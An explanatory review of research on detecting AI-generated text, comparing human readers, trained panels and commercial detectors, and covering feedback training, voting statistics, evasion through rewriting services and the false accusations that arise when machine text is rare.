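The Czech readers in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* received much more feedback than Clark's readers did. A randomly chosen group learned the right answer after each of the 17 pairs of passages, while the others saw their results only at the end.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs | 55.4% | 65.1% |
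| Margin of error | 52.0–58.7% | 62.4–67.8% |
| Equivalent accuracy on single texts | 54% | 61% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

In the researchers' statistical model, a typical reader with feedback improved during the session, from about 55% accuracy on the first pair to about 75% on the last. Actual scores varied a lot from pair to pair, so the final figure is approximate. Readers without feedback showed no clear improvement.

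Feedback hardly changed how confident readers were on average, but it made their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Without feedback, the odds of a right answer fell by about 13% with each extra point of confidence, and readers were right less than half the time when they gave the highest rating. Readers with feedback did much better on the answers they felt surest about.

Feedback may work better than instructions because it corrects whichever mistaken belief a reader holds. An instruction to ignore grammar helps only those who were relying on grammar. With feedback, someone who assumes that the smoother passage is human will repeatedly see that assumption fail and can drop it, even if nobody anticipated the mistake. Readers can also pick up clues from the labelled passages that they couldn't put into words.

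The results fit this explanation. Several readers without feedback, but none with it, were wrong far more often than right, as though they were following a bad rule throughout. When readers found the human passage easier to read, their odds of a right answer were nearly eight times as high without feedback and 3.4 times as high with it. Readers without feedback also did better when the machine passage was more formal than the human one, which matched their stereotype of AI writing. Formality made no clear difference for readers with feedback.

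The amount of feedback may matter too. Readers given Clark's worked examples, the most successful of the three methods, also learned whether they were right, but only on three texts.

It's unclear how long the improvement lasts or whether it carries over to other models. The Czech study used text from only one model, GPT-4o, on one setting, and tested participants only during the training session. They may have learned to recognize habits peculiar to that model. One of Russell's experienced readers went from excellent to nearly useless at detection when a new model didn't write as the reader expected, and newly trained readers could have the same problem.

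### Practice in a guessing game

Dugan and colleagues built feedback into their game, RoFT. Each passage has ten sentences, and a person always wrote the first. The player reveals the rest one at a time and stops at the first that seems machine-written. Stopping at the first machine-written sentence earns five points, each sentence of delay loses one, and stopping too early earns nothing. The game then shows the player where the machine-written text began.

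In the 2020 trial, crowd workers showed little or no improvement over ten rounds, although they saw the answer every time. The researchers paid them for finishing, whatever their score.

The larger study in *Real or Fake Text?* suggests that motivation or guidance helps reviewers improve with practice. Two sections of a university AI course played the game, mostly with text from GPT-2. One section received fixed course credit for 30 minutes of play. The other received credit in proportion to points scored, along with a detailed guide to model errors. Scores rose with the number of rounds played in the second section (a correlation of 0.42) but not in the first (−0.06).

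The second section had both the guide and the incentive, so the comparison can't show which of them helped. In an exit survey, having read the guide predicted a player's score better than any other answer, but keen students are also more likely to read a guide.

Across both sections, players found the exact boundary 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. They averaged more than 2.5 points on rounds where they cited a lack of common sense, an irrelevant sentence or a contradiction, but 1.78 where they cited bad grammar. Those scores reflect GPT-2's weaknesses, and a guide for current models would need different examples.

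Reviewers seem to learn little from repetition without such support. Kalashnikova and colleagues found a learning effect of 0.1–0.2% in *TURING*, where participants averaged about 37 usable judgments each, and called it practically negligible. Loth and colleagues recommend short, focused training sessions because accuracy in their study fell after about 30 fragments, though few participants judged that many.

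### When a majority vote helps

Suppose that *n* reviewers, an odd number, judge a text independently, and each has a probability *p* of being right. The probability that the majority is right is:

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* reviewers from *n*. For a panel of five, the formula adds the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five are right:

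P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If each reviewer is right 70% of the time, these come to 30.9%, 36.0% and 16.8%, or about 84% in all.

| Each reviewer is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 59% | 69% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 90% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Voting amplifies reviewers' existing tendency to be right or wrong. Reviewers who are right 55% of the time would need a panel of about 270 to reach 95% accuracy. If they are right only 40% of the time, as readers were in one of the short-story experiments, adding members makes the panel less accurate.

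Shared mistakes can cancel the benefit of a panel even when its reviewers do better than chance. Suppose half the texts are easy, and each reviewer is right about them 95% of the time, while the other half are misleading, and each reviewer is right about them 45% of the time. Individual reviewers average 70%. A panel of five also averages about 70%, because it gains about as much on the easy texts as it loses on the misleading ones. A panel of 25 averages only 65%.

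Russell and colleagues' panel remained nearly perfect at detecting o1-pro's articles, even though one of its five members labeled almost everything human-written. The other four rarely missed the same article.

### Panels that talk

Reviewers can also discuss a text before deciding. In *Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave 49 freelancers 14 news articles of three paragraphs each. GPT-2 or GPT-3.5 had written one paragraph in each article, so a random guess would be right a third of the time. The freelancers first worked alone, then discussed the same articles by text chat in groups of two or three. Half the groups also had a chatbot that asked questions to encourage discussion but gave no answers.

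| | Alone | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Groups without the chatbot | 45.8% | 54.8% |
| Groups with the chatbot | 48.9% | 57.4% |

The chatbot made no clear difference to accuracy. Discussion seems to have improved accuracy more than a vote would have. If three reviewers like these made independent mistakes and broke ties at random, their vote would be right about 50% of the time, and a vote between two would be no more accurate than one reviewer alone.

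But the freelancers were also seeing every article for the second time, and nobody reread the articles alone for comparison. Some of the nine-point gain may therefore come from rereading. The statistical tests treated each answer as independent, although people in a group influence one another, so the gain is less certain than the published figures suggest.

### Software that helps a reader

*GLTR* introduced software that lets the reader decide whether a machine wrote a text. A small language model predicts each word from the words around it, and the software colours the actual word by its rank among the predictions. A word is green if it ranks in the top 10, yellow if in the top 100, red if in the top 1,000, and purple otherwise. Machine text is mostly green and yellow because models tend to choose probable words. In the researchers' tests, people used words from outside the top 100 about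 2.4 times as often as the machines did.

Colour-coding the text raised students' accuracy from 54.2% to 72.3%. Three of the five texts in each round were machine-written, so someone who always answered "fake" would have scored 60%. Students answering "fake" more often could therefore explain part of the rise, but not all of it.

The students may not have added much to the software. A simple program that used only the share of words in each colour could tell the machine text from the human one in about 87% of pairs, equivalent to about 79% accuracy on single texts. The comparison is rough because the program and the students judged different sets of texts.

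The method depends on the model choosing probable words. Someone could evade it by making the model choose unlikely ones, but the researchers point out that this would make the text less coherent, which might help human readers detect it.

*Show, Don't TELL* (2026) presents a detector that gives specific evidence with each verdict, so that users can check it. The researchers suggest that such explanations could train people to spot machine text unaided. GLTR's developers hoped for the same in 2019, but their study did not retest the students without the tool's colour highlighting.

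### How current detectors compare with people

Most detectors give a verdict or a score without needing a reader. On the texts in *TURING*, two detectors were right 88% of the time and people about 59%. Russell and colleagues ran several detectors on the same 300 articles that their experienced readers judged:

| | Machine articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged | Caught in the disguised o1-pro batch |
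|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experienced readers | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Average experienced reader | 87% | 6% | 74% |
| Pangram (commercial) | 98% | 2% | 90% |
| GPTZero (commercial) | 85% | 1% | 47% |
| Binoculars (free) | 67% | 1% | 7% |

Pangram did better than the average experienced reader and nearly as well as all five together. Accuracy varies widely between detectors. GPTZero missed half of the disguised articles, and Binoculars missed almost all of them. In a 2025 study of German academic writing, which Ramos also lists, both the detectors and the 63 lecturers did only slightly better than chance.

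Detectors face the same trade-off as human reviewers between missing machine text and falsely accusing people. A detector gives each text a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which to call it machine-written. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose starting with a limit on false accusations, such as 0.5% of human texts. The user sets each detector's threshold to stay within that limit, then picks the detector that misses the least machine text. They tested four detectors on 1,992 passages, and only Pangram met the 0.5% limit while catching machine text reliably. Chicago Booth's *Digital inkpot* gives the miss rates in that test as 2–4% for Pangram, up to 2% for GPTZero and 10–40% for a third commercial detector, Originality.ai.

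### Text that imitates an author

The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial detectors on text from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It gave each model five passages by a real author and had it write a new one in the same style. Each model also wrote a passage on the same topic from a prompt of a few words, such as a request for a story about a lost dog.

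| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Missed, simple prompt | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Missed, imitation of an author | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Missed, imitation of scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |
| Missed, imitation of fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |

A user who supplied five samples could therefore get about a quarter of imitated scientific passages past each detector. Epoch AI counted "mixed" verdicts as misses, and counting them as catches would lower Pangram's overall miss rate on imitations from 10% to 6%. No people judged these passages, so there is no evidence that a reader would have caught the ones the software missed. Human reviewers also struggle with scientific writing.

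Rewriting software can be even more effective at evading detection. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero each missed over 96% of machine-written text after a service called Undetectable AI had rewritten it. Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram robust a year earlier, but they tested it against a different program, StealthGPT. How well a detector performs against one rewriting program is a poor guide to how it will perform against another.

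Detectors can also flag human writing that a language model has only lightly edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that Pangram flagged 64–80% of human-written scientific abstracts after a model made small changes to them, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. But in a test by the organisers of NeurIPS's position paper track, Pangram flagged none of the passages from ten older papers that GPT-5.5 had proofread or lightly edited (NeurIPS, 2026). Ten papers are too few to rule out a substantial error rate, and the two tests may have used different instructions for light editing.

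The organisers were enforcing a rule that people must write their papers themselves and use AI only for copy-editing. They had Pangram check passages of about 100 words instead of its usual 250 to 350, so that a little machine text would not cause a long passage to be flagged. This cut the share of papers with at least 90% of their passages flagged from 42.7% to 12.7%. It also made detection less sensitive, as the average share of flagged passages in ten papers written by ChatGPT fell from 100% to 91%.

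Of 969 submissions, the organisers rejected 77 on the score alone. They rejected another 101 with lower scores because of additional evidence, such as an author's statement that no AI was used. For 123 more, they requested drafts showing that people had developed the content. Drafts provide evidence that the finished text cannot, and can clear an author whose style resembles a machine's.

### When machine text is rare

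Most of these tests used equal numbers of human and machine texts. If machine text is much rarer, even a low false positive rate can produce more false accusations than correct ones. With *b* as the share of texts that machines wrote, the share of flags that are correct is:

(true positive rate × b) ÷ [true positive rate × b + false positive rate × (1 − b)]

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 texts, and machines wrote 50 of them. The first three rows use the rates of Russell's readers, and the last uses those of a hypothetical detector that catches 97% of machine text and wrongly flags 0.5% of human text.

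| | Machine texts flagged, of 50 | Human texts flagged, of 950 | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers inexperienced with LLMs | 28 | 499 | 5% |
| Experienced LLM users, first batch | 46 | 31 | 60% |
| Experienced LLM users, later batches | 43 | 59 | 42% |
| Detector | 48 or 49 | About 5 | 91% |

The inexperienced readers would flag more than half of all the texts and be right about 5% of the time, the same as picking texts at random. The experienced readers would flag about 78 texts at their first-batch rates, and about 60% of those flags would be correct. At their rates from the later batches, which are a fairer guide, more than half of their flags would be wrong, even though they are about 90% accurate on an even mix of human and generated texts.

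A journal could have software check every article and a panel of experienced readers check only the ones it flags. At $10 each, reading the 53 or so flagged articles would cost about $530, compared with $10,000 for all 1,000. The panel would clear the wrongly accused authors only if it didn't make the same mistakes as the software, and it would never see the machine-written articles the software missed.
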